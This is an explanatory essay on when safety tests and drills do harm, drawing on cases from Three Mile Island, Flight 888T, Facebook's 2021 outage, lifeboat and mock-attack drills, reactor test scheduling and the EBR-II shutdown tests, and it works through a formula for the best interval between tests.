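The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* attributes the accident to a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures. The commission found that equipment failures started the accident and that poorly trained staff then turned a minor incident into a serious one.

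### When the safeguard is already broken

XL Airways Germany had leased an Airbus A320 from Air New Zealand, and the lease required a flight to check the aircraft's systems before its return. Flight 888T took off from Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November 2008. Two German pilots flew it, with an Air New Zealand pilot seated behind them. Three Air New Zealand engineers and one from New Zealand's aviation authority were also aboard, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

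One item on the list was a check of the low-speed protection. As an aircraft slows, the pilot has to raise the nose to keep it in the air, which increases the angle at which the wings meet the airflow. Beyond a certain angle, the wings lose much of their lift and the aircraft stalls. The A320's computers measure this angle with small vanes on the outside of the fuselage. As the angle nears the limit, the computers stop the automatic trim (which adjusts the tail to hold the nose up), then apply full power, and finally prevent the nose from rising any further, however hard the pilot pulls back. To test these protections, the crew slows the aircraft and checks whether each one comes on at the correct speed.

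The sensors had a hidden fault because workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water three days earlier, probably without properly taping over the gaps around the sensors. Water got into at least two of the three. It froze soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet, and two of the vanes stuck at angles normal for cruising, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report. After that, the computers could not use those vanes to detect that the aircraft was close to a stall.

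The crew could have discovered this safely. Airbus's manual for such checks required a height of at least 10,000 feet. It also told crews to agree on minimum speeds beforehand, to expect that the protection might not work, and to decide how they would break off the check if it didn't. An agreed minimum speed is a stop condition, a limit at which a test must be abandoned. At a safe height, a crew that reached its minimum speed before the protection came on would have added power and recorded the check as failed.

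Airbus wrote the manual for crews that included a test pilot and a test engineer. Air New Zealand had taken its list of checks from that manual, but none of the three pilots had trained to do them. An air traffic controller had refused to let them carry out test manoeuvres among ordinary traffic, so they were fitting in checks where they could. When the aircraft was already on its approach to Perpignan, the captain decided to postpone or drop the low-speed check, but he changed his mind after they came out below the cloud.

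They began the check at about 4,000 feet. The captain asked what speeds to use, and the pilot from Air New Zealand told him to keep pulling back until the protection came on. He did, but it never came on. Without the protection to stop it, the automatic trim moved the tail fully into the nose-up position. The third sensor, which was still working, set off the stall warning at 99 knots.

The captain applied full power and pushed the nose down. Extra power tends to raise the nose on this aircraft, and the tail was still set nose-up. Together, these effects were too strong for his controls. He needed to reduce power or wind the trim back by hand. The computers had by then stopped adjusting the trim, and the displays showed a message to use manual trim, but nobody did. The nose rose to 57 degrees and the speed fell below 40 knots. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning,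 killing everyone aboard.

According to the Aviation Safety Network, the BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an "improvised demonstration" of a protection that could not trigger because the sensors were blocked. The BEA also criticised the low height, the crew's failure to use the speeds in their programme, and the lack of rules for flights of this kind. "Demonstration" seems the right word, because the crew flew as if they already knew that the protection worked, when a crew testing a safety device has to allow for the chance that it is broken.

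Facebook also relied on a safeguard with a hidden fault. Its data centres exchange information over a private network of fibre-optic cables, the backbone, and engineers often take part of it offline for repairs. During one such repair on 4 October 2021, somebody issued a command to check how much capacity was available, but it disconnected the entire backbone. *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), by Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, explains that the company's tool for checking such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug prevented it.

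This case is useful because a second safeguard, working as designed, made the outage worse, although the backbone is not emergency equipment and the check was routine rather than a safety test. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that turn a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. When a site can't reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as faulty and withdraws the routes that other networks use to find it. This works when one site has a problem, because users can go to another. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes, and Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram disappeared from the internet for about six hours.

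The engineers then had trouble getting in to fix it. Their usual remote access ran over the network that had failed, their backup access was down too, and many of their diagnostic tools needed the missing address servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security meant to keep intruders out also slowed the repair. Communications of the ACM notes press reports that other employees couldn't log in to the company's internal tools either.

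Facebook credits its earlier failure drills, which it calls "storms", with helping it recover. In a storm, the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test the rest of its systems. After the engineers restored the backbone, a sudden return of users could have crashed the systems again. Individual data centres had been drawing tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sharp rise could have damaged anything from electrical equipment to stored data. Janardhan wrote that the storms had taught staff how to bring the load back gradually, and that the services returned without another systemwide failure.

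Facebook credited its "storm" drills with helping it recover from the outage, but nobody can compare that recovery with one by staff who had never run a storm. The claim is convincing for the last stage, because restarting a region after a drill is much the same job. The drills helped less with the earlier stages. Facebook had never run one that took down the whole backbone network. Such a drill might have shown that the engineers' tools would fail along with the network, but it might also have caused the outage.

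### Which failures were coming anyway?

The table separates what each test or its preparations did from the faults that were already there.

| Case | Disturbed running equipment | Removed a protection | Left something unrestored | Existing or hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | Open flame beside live cables | Gas extinguishing system off | | Flammable foam; cables for both sets of safety equipment together |
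| ING Bank | Gas released around working drives | | | Drives apparently unable to withstand the discharge |
| Shika | | Control rods lost their support | | Rods could slip after a valve error |
| Three Mile Island | | Feedwater valves closed for a test | Valves probably not reopened | Relief valve that stuck open, unrelated to the test |
| XL Airways | Aircraft slowed almost to a stall | | | Frozen sensors |
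| Facebook | Command cut off a live network | | | Bug in the tool that checked commands |

Facebook would probably have had a serious outage at some point even if its engineers had not run this check. They did this kind of maintenance all the time, so another bad command would eventually have run into the same bug unless somebody had found it first. A different command might have cut off less of the network, though.

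The test at ING was done without enough care for the hard drives, but it exposed a real weakness. The drives would have been damaged the first time the gas was released, whether because of a fire or by accident. That might never have happened, since many data centres never have a fire and the bank could have switched to solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, before any release. But if a fire had come first, the bank would have had to deal with the flames and the ruined drives at the same time.

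The accident at Three Mile Island would probably have been much the same if nobody had ever tested the feedwater valves, because the stuck relief valve would still have drained the reactor. The test apparently disabled a working protection, but that mistake would have mattered more in an accident where the relief valve closed properly and the core depended on the steam generators.

Browns Ferry is harder to judge. Comey thought a major fire at the plant was only a matter of time, and he had good reason to think so while the candles were in use, since they had already started one fire that week. If the plant had switched to an airflow gauge, something else would have had to ignite the foam and the badly placed cables. An electrical fault or a welder could eventually have done so, and the two sets of safety equipment would have been just as exposed. Using candles was an avoidable mistake, but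 the wiring was a flaw in the plant that the NRC's later rules treated as a problem for the whole industry.

Without the low-speed check, Flight 888T would very likely have landed normally in Frankfurt, even with two frozen sensors. The fault would still have endangered any later crew that flew too slowly while the sensors were stuck. But airline pilots rarely fly that close to a stall, and mechanics might have found the water first or it might have dried out.

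Of the six cases, the chain reaction at Shika is the least likely to have happened without the test. The rods slipped because of what staff did to the valves while preparing the test, which they would have no reason to do while the plant was running. The slips at other reactors also happened during inspections, so the same staff might have made the same mistake at the next inspection.

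## How often do drills and tests do harm, and how much testing is worthwhile?

Accident reports can show how an exercise does harm, but not how often. To work out a rate, we also need the number of exercises that went well, and hardly anyone counts those. For example, a hospital notes a trouble-free monthly generator test in its logbook, while newspapers report a test that blacks out a ward.

Hawaii's emergency agency is a rare case where somebody counted the drills. The agency had run through its missile checklist 26 times before the false alert, so one run in 27 sent a warning to the public. That rate is a poor guide to missile drills in general, because nobody would have counted Hawaii's drills if one hadn't gone wrong. Other agencies may have held hundreds without incident.

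The number of accidents can be wrong too, since companies sometimes hide them, as Hokuriku Electric did at Shika.

Even a long run of harmless tests is only limited evidence that testing is safe. If each test has a probability p of doing harm, the chance that n tests in a row do none is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after 300 harmless tests, an engineer can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1% per test, but it could easily be 0.5%.

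### Lifeboat drills

One of the few counts of harm concerns ships' lifeboats, which crews lower over the side to practise abandoning ship. *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, covers ten years of the branch's records. In that time, accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear killed 12 seafarers, and the branch received no reports of a crew using a lifeboat to evacuate a ship.

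The study puts these deaths at 16% of all deaths on merchant ships, but its tables list 73 other deaths, which makes the share 14%. Falling overboard and entering confined spaces each killed as many people. MAIB also counted 87 injuries, but the true number may be 80, because seven are from a category of accident that, according to the main text, injured nobody. The summary attributes all the accidents to training and testing, but the main text attributes only most of them to these activities.

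All but one of the deaths happened while a crew was lowering, launching or recovering a boat. Seven deaths involved the hooks that hold the boat on its wires, including six in a single accident. International rules required ships built after 1 July 1986 to have hooks that could release a boat even with its weight on them. In a typical design, a rotating cam holds each hook shut. If the crew doesn't turn the cam fully back into place when they recover the boat, the boat's weight pushes on the cam with more leverage and can force the hook open at any time before the next launch. The boat then hangs from its other end, which often tears away, dropping the boat into the water, sometimes upside down.

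So a crew can complete one drill without trouble but leave a hidden fault that kills people at the next. MAIB blamed poor training and maintenance, but also the equipment. The mechanism was complicated, crews could hardly see it from where they stood, and some manuals were so bad that crews ignored them.

These figures don't give a rate, because MAIB counted accidents and not drills. The death rate would be one per 5,000 drills if the ships had held 60,000 lifeboat drills in those ten years, but one per 50,000 if they had held 600,000.

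MAIB concluded that there had been "no balancing payoff in lives saved", and asked the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to study whether ships needed lifeboats at all. Ten years of one country's records are too few to answer that question, because crews rarely have to abandon ship and a single evacuation of a large passenger ship could save far more than 12 people. In May 1999 everyone aboard the cruise ship *Sun Vista* got away safely in calm conditions in the Malacca Strait, although investigators found many faults with its lifeboats.

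The drills may not have prepared crews very well, though. Captains sensibly hold them in good weather, so nobody finds out how the crew and the launching gear would perform in a storm. Accidents in drills can also make people avoid the equipment. When one ferry's engine room caught fire, the crew got the lifeboats ready, but the captain sent people out through a side door into tugs and rescue boats. He couldn't clearly explain why, and MAIB suspected he didn't fully trust the lifeboats.

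A study by shipping industry bodies in 2000 also found that most lifeboat accidents happened during routine drills and maintenance, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual. Most of the people killed or injured were inside the boat. MAIB thought that launching boats empty would eliminate the risk to occupants but might make the boats hard to control. International rules have since changed to let crews launch a lifeboat for a drill with nobody aboard, so they can practise with the launching gear without anyone being inside if a hook opens and the boat falls. The 2001 figures predate this change, so they may overstate the danger of a lifeboat drill today.

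Launching boats empty doesn't correct bad maintenance or stop people from overriding safety devices. On 13 February 2001, twelve days after MAIB published its study, the crew of the container ship *Nicolai Maersk* held a lifeboat drill in Auckland. As they hoisted the boat back up, the winch motor kept cutting out. To keep it running, they worked an electrical switch by hand, which also bypassed the switches meant to stop the winch in time. The winch pulled the boat's supporting arms hard against their stops and both wires broke, according to *Container vessel Nicolai Maersk fatality during lifeboat drill*, a report by New Zealand's accident investigators, TAIC.

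A wrongly assembled winch brake caused a milder accident on the research vessel *Marine Explorer*. A lifeboat ran down onto a quay and into the water, slightly injuring the two men inside. MAIB's *Failure of lifeboat winch brake on research vessel Marine Explorer* advises the owners to keep people out of lifeboats during planned maintenance and other non-emergency work, with some exceptions. The British authorities were still looking for ways to prevent such accidents when the consultants Burness Corlett - Three Quays (2006) studied launching systems for the Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

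### A mock attack in Nairobi

On 30 November 2015, police staged a mock terrorist attack at Strathmore University in Nairobi. According to DW's *Terror drill sparks deadly panic in Nairobi* (2015), they fired guns and set off explosives, and students and staff took the drill for a real attack. They had good reason to, because that April gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabab had killed 147 people at another Kenyan university, in Garissa.

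A 33-year-old staff member died of head injuries after a terrorism drill at Strathmore University in Nairobi. DW reports that the university counted 37 injured, but CTV News' *1 killed in stampede during terrorism drill at Nairobi university* reports a university count of 20. A medical source cited in BBC News' *Woman dies after 'terror drill' at Kenya's Strathmore University* (2015) said most of the injured had jumped from windows. Several students said nobody had told them about the drill beforehand.

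The university made the drill realistic so that it would show how staff, students and the emergency team would respond to an attack. That realism also made the drill deadly, because people who believe they are about to be shot will take desperate risks to escape, and a fall from a window is just as dangerous when the gunmen are actors.

The organisers had time to warn people. The university's head of safety wrote to the police about the drill on 11 November, almost three weeks before it took place, according to Nairobi News' *How Police boss bungled Strathmore University security drill*. Nation's *Disaster agency condemns Strathmore University officials over deadly drill* reports that an official at Kenya's disaster agency called the drill poorly conducted and said his office hadn't known about it. The vice-chancellor apologised and acknowledged that the employee had died because of the drill,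 according to The Standard's *Strathmore management now apologises for botched security drill*.

In July of the same year, a drill at Kenya's Methodist University, in which an armed guard dressed as a militant, injured 13 students, six of them seriously, according to Business Today. We can't tell from two such drills in one year how often mock attacks injure people. Reporters had little reason to cover drills in which no one was hurt, so we don't know how many of those there were.

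### School shooting drills

American schools hold drills, usually much milder, in which pupils practise what to do if a gunman enters the building. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), which Congress requested, states that 95% of US public schools hold them. Millions of children take part, so even a small risk to each child could add up to a lot of harm. But the report's committee found fewer than two dozen studies of how the drills affect pupils and staff.

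Only one of these studies had a control group. In 2007 Zhe and Nickerson randomly assigned 74 pupils in grades 4 to 6 either to half an hour of training and practice or to no drill. The pupils who did the drill knew more about the procedure afterwards and were no more anxious than the others. With so few pupils, though, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

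More than a third of the studies come from one team, Schildkraut and colleagues, who worked in central New York. They surveyed pupils, often thousands of them, before and after drills. The pupils generally felt better prepared afterwards, but they also felt less safe at school in three of the four studies that measured this. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare the same child's answers before and after a drill. Many children filled in only one of the two surveys, which may explain some of the change.

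In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues reported the most alarming results. They collected more than 27 million Twitter posts connected to 114 schools, from the 90 days before and after a drill. After the drills, words associated with stress and anxiety became 42% more common, and words associated with depression 39%. But the researchers had found the schools through a gun violence advocacy group, whose members may have been unusually upset by the drills. They also couldn't tell pupils' posts from those of parents or activists. The study period included the protests after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

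Across the studies, between 10% and 65% of pupils reacted badly to a drill. The range is wide partly because the researchers measured different things, from a moment of worry to symptoms of depression, and often didn't record what the drill involved. Only two studies of actual drills measured pupils' anxiety with well-tested questionnaires, and neither found that it rose. The evidence suggests that drills upset a substantial minority of pupils, but it isn't good enough to estimate how many suffer lasting harm.

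The National Academies recommended that states ban realistic simulations and deception in school drills, and that schools announce every drill in advance. No controlled study has compared realistic drills with calm ones, so this advice rests mostly on professional judgement. In a national survey of about 1,000 teachers, 29% knew of pupils who had suffered trauma or greater anxiety after a drill, and this was more common where drills had more realistic features. Those features were unusual, with 6% of the teachers reporting sounds of gunfire and 5% reporting officers firing blanks. The deaths and injuries in Nairobi are probably better evidence for announcing drills than the school studies are.

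Congress did not ask the committee whether the drills save lives. School shootings are too rare for researchers to measure that directly, but Schildkraut and colleagues checked whether each class followed the procedure by locking the door, turning off the lights, staying out of sight and ignoring a knock. Before any training, 28% of classes did all four. The share rose to 54% in the first drill after training and 81% in the fourth, then stayed at around 80% for five more drills.

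On these figures, classes did nearly all their learning in the first four drills. The later ones may have kept their skills fresh, but nobody has tested how long pupils can go between drills before they begin to forget. If one refresher a year is enough, any further drills upset some pupils for very little benefit.

### Tests that shut down reactors

Nuclear plants are easier to study because they run tests on a fixed schedule, so researchers can estimate how many took place. In a 1992 report, Kim and colleagues used 1985 records from 30 American boiling water reactors. They reviewed 197 disturbances of the kind that cause or require a shutdown, leaving out those at low power, and checked whether any were caused by four routine tests.

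| Test | Usual interval | Disturbances caused in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the valves on the main steam pipes | 3 months | 3 |
| Moving the valves that stop the turbine from spinning too fast | 1 week | 6 |
| Moving the control rods | 1 week | 0 |
| Switching the relays that start safety systems | 3 months | 0 |

These tests caused nine of the 197 disturbances, or just under 5%. Other kinds of test may have caused more. Kim and colleagues warned that one year of data was too little to judge the two tests that had caused none.

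Kim and colleagues estimated that each steam valve test had a 6.7% chance of causing a disturbance, and each turbine valve test a 0.17% chance. The first figure looks high. If 30 reactors each tested their steam valves four times in the year, three disturbances in 120 tests is a rate of 2.5%. The estimates differ because Kim and colleagues used the 30 reactors only to work out what share of disturbances tests had caused. They took the frequency of such disturbances from a risk model of one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since both depend on just three events.

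In the Peach Bottom model, a disturbance of this kind damages the reactor core less than once in a million times. So although the steam valve test went wrong fairly often, each failure carried a very small risk. The test was also useful because it had revealed failed relays and contaminated air supplies at plants.

To compare the two risks, Kim and colleagues converted both into a yearly chance of core damage. With a test every three months, faults that arose between tests contributed about 5.2 in ten million, and disturbances from the tests about 1.8 in ten million. More frequent tests reduce the first number and increase the second, and the two are equal at an interval of 54 days. The operators of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were testing their valves every two weeks, and on these figures, testing less often would have been safer. With the lower estimate of 2.5%, the two numbers are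 equal at about 33 days, still more than twice the interval at Quad Cities.

Kim and colleagues call a test "risk effective" if it detects more risk than it causes. This label can mislead. With a longer interval, more faults build up between tests, so each test detects more risk and looks more effective, although the plant is less safe. The better measure is the sum of the two risks, which in this case is lowest with a 54-day interval. Kim and colleagues thought the plants could extend the interval from 91 to 150 days without an undue increase in risk. By their figures, this would raise the sum by 38%, though from a very low level.

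They also calculated how wear from testing affects emergency diesel generators, using a model that assumes an overhaul restores the machine. With monthly tests, it takes 61 tests, or about five years, for wear from testing to become a bigger risk than the faults the tests detect. With a test every three months, it takes 111 tests, or about 28 years. But a generator that has gone that long without an overhaul is in poor condition, and the total risk is about three times what it is after five years of monthly tests. This seems a better argument for regular overhauls than for testing less.

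Under the rules of the time, plants had to test a generator more often if it had failed too many of its last 100 tests, so the least reliable machines got the most wear from testing.

Test schedules have since become more flexible. Besides the changes it made in 1993, the NRC in 1995 let plants with good results do the full leak test of the reactor's containment once in ten years instead of three times. A 2007 industry procedure in the NRC's public records lets plants change many of their own test intervals, provided they estimate the effect on the risk of core damage, add up the effects of all such changes and review them periodically. Fewer tests also save the plants money, so safety was not the only motive.

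### The best interval between tests

The same trade-off applies to any standby system that someone can harm by testing. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, worked on it for the NRC, and Choi and Jiang later modelled it for a shutdown system in a Canadian type of reactor. A simple version needs only five numbers:

- f, the number of hidden faults that arise per year
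- d, the number of emergencies per year
- L, the loss if the system fails in an emergency
- p, the probability that a test does harm
- H, the size of that harm, in the same units as L

If the owner tests the system every T years, a fault lasts for half the interval on average, so the system is broken for about fT/2 of the time. With d emergencies a year, missed faults cost dLfT/2 a year on average. The owner also runs 1/T tests a year, and each does an average harm of pH. The total yearly cost is

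C = dLfT/2 + pH/T.

Lengthening the interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The cost is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which is where dLf/2 = pH/T². Solving for T gives

T = √(2pH/(dLf)).

For example, an imaginary sprinkler system might develop a hidden fault once in ten years (f = 0.1), in a building that has a fire once in 50 years (d = 0.02). A fire without sprinklers costs £1 million (L), and one test in a hundred (p = 0.01) floods a room at a cost of £50,000 (H). Then 2pH = £1,000 and dLf = £2,000, so the best interval between tests is √0.5, or about 0.7 years. If one test in ten floods a room, the best interval is √5, or about 2.2 years.

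| Interval | Yearly cost of missed faults | Total if p = 0.01 | Total if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 | 6.1 | 60.1 |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 2.3 | 20.3 |
| 0.71 years | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 2.24 years | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

If nobody ever tested the sprinklers, they would eventually break and stay broken, and fires would cost 20 a year on average. So with the riskier test, testing every month costs three times as much as never testing.

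The owner doesn't need to know these numbers precisely. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of p, the owner would have to misjudge p by a factor of four to be that far off. This helps in cases like the steam valves, where p is so uncertain.

Making the test safer helps more than changing the schedule. When p is 0.1, the annual cost is 4.5 even at the best testing interval. If a plumber can reduce p to 0.01, the owner can test three times as often and the annual cost falls to 1.4.

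The formula assumes, among other things, that fT is small, because fT/2 overstates the fraction of time the system is broken when the interval is long. In the first example fT is 0.07, which is small enough. In the second it is 0.22, and the exact calculation gives a best interval of about 2.4 years instead of 2.2.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault and that somebody repairs each one immediately. Hawaii's warning staff never practised the whole checklist, so drilling twice as often would not have shown them that they had no message ready to correct a false alert. If a replacement part for the sprinklers takes six months to arrive, they stay broken for those six months however often the owner tests them.

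Finally, p and f may depend on the interval between tests. Kim and colleagues pointed out that staff who rarely run a test are more likely to make mistakes in it, and they advised against extending an interval to more than about twice its length. But frequent testing can also make faults more common by causing wear.

### When a test could cause a catastrophe

If a sprinkler test floods a room, the owner can pay for the repairs and keep testing. But some tests can do as much damage as the emergency they are meant to prepare for. At Chernobyl, a test of a safety feature destroyed the reactor.

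Suppose a bad test of the sprinklers could burn the building down, so that H and L are both 1,000. Testing every year instead of every two years would reduce the average loss from missed faults by 1 a year, but the extra half a test a year would cause an average loss of 500 × p. The extra tests are worthwhile only if p is below one in 500. By the rule given earlier, the owner would need about 1,500 harmless tests to be fairly confident of that, which would take 1,500 years at one test a year. Owners of similar buildings could pool their records, but this helps only if their equipment and staff are alike.

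The problem is worse when the test could do far more damage than the emergency. Suppose H is a million, and engineers have run the test 300 times without harm. That record is consistent with a p of one in a million, which gives a best interval of one year. It is also consistent with a p of nearly 1%, for which the formula gives about 100 years. An interval that long is far outside the range where the formula works, and means that nobody should run the test.

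The formula also relies on averages, so it gives the same interval for a 1% chance of losing 50 and a one in two million chance of losing a million, both of which average 0.5. An owner can recover from the smaller loss and learn from it, but after the larger one there may be no plant left to test, and many of those harmed may never have agreed to the test.

Spacing the tests further apart reduces this danger but can't remove it. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a plant that tests every year for 40 years has about a 4% chance of one. Testing every two years reduces that to about 2%. It makes more sense to first set a limit on the chance of catastrophe over the plant's whole life, and then use the formula only for schedules within that limit. If a single test would exceed the limit, no interval is long enough, and the engineers need a safer way to look for the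 fault.

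## What makes a hazardous live test safe enough to run?

Three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho cut off cooling to a nuclear reactor running at full power, after bypassing the emergency shutdowns that would normally have responded. The reactor shut itself down without damage.

The US Department of Energy owned this reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), and Argonne National Laboratory ran it. It had about 2% of the capacity of many commercial reactors, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and its coolant was liquid sodium instead of water. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Fades* explains that Argonne wanted to prove that the laws of physics could keep a reactor safe without complicated emergency systems or faultless staff.

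### Turning off the pumps

EBR-II ran on metal fuel, which expands when it gets hot. This moves the uranium atoms further apart, so more neutrons escape and the chain reaction weakens. The sodium and steel in the core also expand, with the same effect. The engineers expected that if the pumps stopped, the core would heat up and the heat would end the reaction.

Staff at the EBR-II reactor simulated a blackout on 3 April 1986. Sumner and Wei (2012) describe the sequence in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*. The staff ran the reactor at 60 MW until its temperatures were steady. They switched off the motors that moved the control rods but left the scram working. They then replaced the scrams that respond to a loss of coolant flow with one that would act if the core got too hot. Finally, they cut the power to the pumps, which took about 95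 seconds to stop. After that, the sodium circulated mostly because hot liquid rises, with some help from a small battery-powered pump. The staff did not touch the controls until the test was over.

Sodium normally left the reactor at 473°C. In the test, the core heated up substantially, reached its peak temperature after about 90 seconds and then cooled as the power fell towards zero, according to *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues, 1987). *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) gives a worst-case prediction of 802°C for the metal casing of the hottest fuel. Sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core closely followed the paper's lower, central prediction. *Full-core coupled neutronic/thermal-hydraulic modelling of the EBR-II SHRT-45R transient* (Caron, Bonifetto and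 colleagues, 2018) describes a later simulation of the test with an upper limit of 727°C, which the paper says left some margin above the temperatures in the test.

Later that day the staff brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the flow in the second sodium loop, which carried heat away to the steam plant. The engineers could predict the result with a short calculation. When a reactor loses power its fuel cools and contracts, which pushes the reactivity back up. In EBR-II, going from full power to zero added about 0.30β, where β is the fraction of neutrons that come out late. Each extra degree in the sodium entering the core took away about 0.0072β. The two effects cancel when that sodium has warmed by

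0.30 / 0.0072 ≈ 42°C,

so the reaction should have nearly stopped by then. In the test, the temperature levelled off about 45°C above where it started.

Both tests kept a scram (emergency shutdown) available. The first had a substitute scram, and in the second the normal scrams stayed on but were not needed. An Idaho National Laboratory summary makes the tests sound more reckless than they were by stating that the operators took the reactor's shutdown systems out of service.

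### Two years of smaller tests

Pete Planchon, who led the tests, recalled in Idaho Falls Magazine's *A Look Back* (2021) that the programme took almost two years and 50 tests. In June 1984 his team began with easier ones, such as stopping the pumps and scramming the reactor together. Planchon, Singer and colleagues (1985), in *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests*, report that safety groups at Argonne and the Department of Energy approved the analysis before the tests began. The team ran the tests from least to most severe and compared each result with its prediction before deciding whether to continue.

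Next, the team ran 19 tests in which it stopped the pumps without a scram, starting in May 1985 at a sixth of full power. The temperatures below are the highest the team predicted for the fuel's casing.

| Starting power | Time for pumps to stop | Predicted worst-case temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 19–85 seconds | 613–679°C |
| 50% | 200–300 seconds | 585–676°C |
| 100% | 300–600 seconds | 604–672°C |
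| 50% | 95 seconds | 622–635°C |
| 70% | 95 seconds | 713°C |
| 90% | 95 seconds | 774°C |
| 100% | 95 seconds | 802°C |

So the engineers tried full power with pumps that slowed gently, faster stops at lower power, and full power with the faster stops. The last two tests in the table could exceed 715°C, the reactor's normal limit for this kind of disturbance. To find out whether the fuel could withstand that, they heated samples in furnaces, then kept one fuel assembly hot inside EBR-II until it failed. The fuel lasted longer than they had predicted, and when a casing split, it released some gas but did no harm.

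For every test, Planchon and colleagues also worked out what would happen if an unrelated accident struck at the worst possible moment. They found that a control rod moving out of the core could easily overpower the natural shutdown, so they switched off the rod motors. Pumps that stopped too quickly at high power could also overheat the fuel, and the team used that calculation to set the temperature that would trigger the special scram. In the tests with less margin, a computer also compared the pumps' speed with the plan and would have dropped a control rod if the pumps slowed too fast.

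The written procedures listed each test's limits and what the operators should do if they reached one. Staff walked through the steps in the plant beforehand. They had to turn a key to replace the normal scrams with the special one, a precaution against leaving the normal protection bypassed after the test.

### Careful engineers or a forgiving reactor?

In *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II Heat Removal Tests* (2016), John Kotek, a former head of the Department of Energy's nuclear office, credited both the staff and the reactor. The tests were less like the Chernobyl disaster than he suggested when he wrote that they created the kind of conditions that led to it. EBR-II lost all its main pumps, while the flow at Chernobyl fell only slightly before the scram. That scram probably set off the explosion, whereas EBR-II would have survived one easily.

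The two tests shared the idea of running pumps on the energy left in a spinning machine. At EBR-II, the engineers had altered the controls so that the motor-generators kept driving the pumps for longer during a blackout. Without that change, the pumps would have stopped in about a minute and the core would have got hotter. The sodium also entered the core about 27°C cooler than usual. The engineers had lowered its temperature in some of the 1984 tests to gain a safety margin, and may have done so again. So the test shows what a slightly modified EBR-II could survive.

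An older Argonne reactor, EBR-I, helps separate the effect of procedure from that of design. Under some conditions its reactivity rose as it got hotter, and on 29 November 1955 the staff tried to investigate this by heating the fuel with the coolant flow shut off. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* recounts that Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, had disconnected the safety devices that would have ended the test early, and had warned the government that a badly timed scram could melt the core. At the critical moment an assistant misunderstood an instruction and inserted a slow control rod instead of a fast one. The operator reached over and pressed the right button two seconds late, and about half the core melted. The engineer Touran (2022) points out that one automatic scram was still connected, but its setting was too high to prevent the damage.

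| | EBR-I, 1955 | Chernobyl, 1986 | EBR-II, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of losing cooling | Could raise the power | Raised the power when output was low | Lowered the power |
| Approval | Argonne, which warned the government of a possible meltdown | Plant managers, who treated it as an electrical test | Argonne and government safety groups, for the 1984 series |
| Starting conditions | Very low power, with the coolant flow shut off | 200 MW instead of the planned 700, with a margin of about 8 rods instead of at least 15 | Steady full power, as planned |
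| How the test would stop | Mainly by hand, within seconds | Limits that the staff overrode, and a scram that could raise the power | Automatically, if the core got too hot |
| Result | Half the core melted | The reactor exploded | No damage |

EBR-II stayed safe after the pumps stopped mainly because it lost reactivity as it heated. Chernobyl's reactor could gain reactivity as it heated, so stopping all its pumps and waiting would have been unsafe however thorough the paperwork. Planchon and colleagues expected larger reactors with metal fuel to behave like EBR-II, but thought that reactors with the more common oxide fuel would respond much less well.

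Better procedure could have prevented the Chernobyl explosion even without a better reactor. If the staff had followed a rule of stopping the test below 700 MW, they would have abandoned it when the power collapsed. A nuclear safety review might also have brought in the designers who knew about the faulty control rods. Procedure mattered at EBR-II too, because the reactor's design alone could not have protected it from either of the two dangers the team found. The staff at EBR-I knew the risk and told the government about it, but their plan relied on two people reacting correctly within seconds.

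### Breaking live computer services on purpose

Technology companies run hazardous live tests far more often than reactor engineers do. A large online service consists of thousands of programs that depend on each other in ways that nobody fully understands, so the companies switch parts of it off to see what else fails. These tests usually risk errors and lost revenue rather than lives.

Google has held company-wide disaster tests, called DiRT, since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran them, described one in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). A data centre had to run on diesel generators during an imaginary power cut, and its staff needed to buy more fuel. They didn't know Google had a procedure for emergency spending, so they found somebody willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card. A simulation of the electrical equipment alone would not have revealed that problem.

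Another Google test caused an outage. In *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google staff, Corey Adam Baye recounts that engineers blocked access to a database to find hidden dependencies on it. Although the test blocked only one database in a hundred, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems within minutes. The engineers stopped the test immediately and tried to roll back the change, but the rollback failed. They restored access within an hour by another method they had already tested. Google then required engineers to test the rollback before any large test of this kind.

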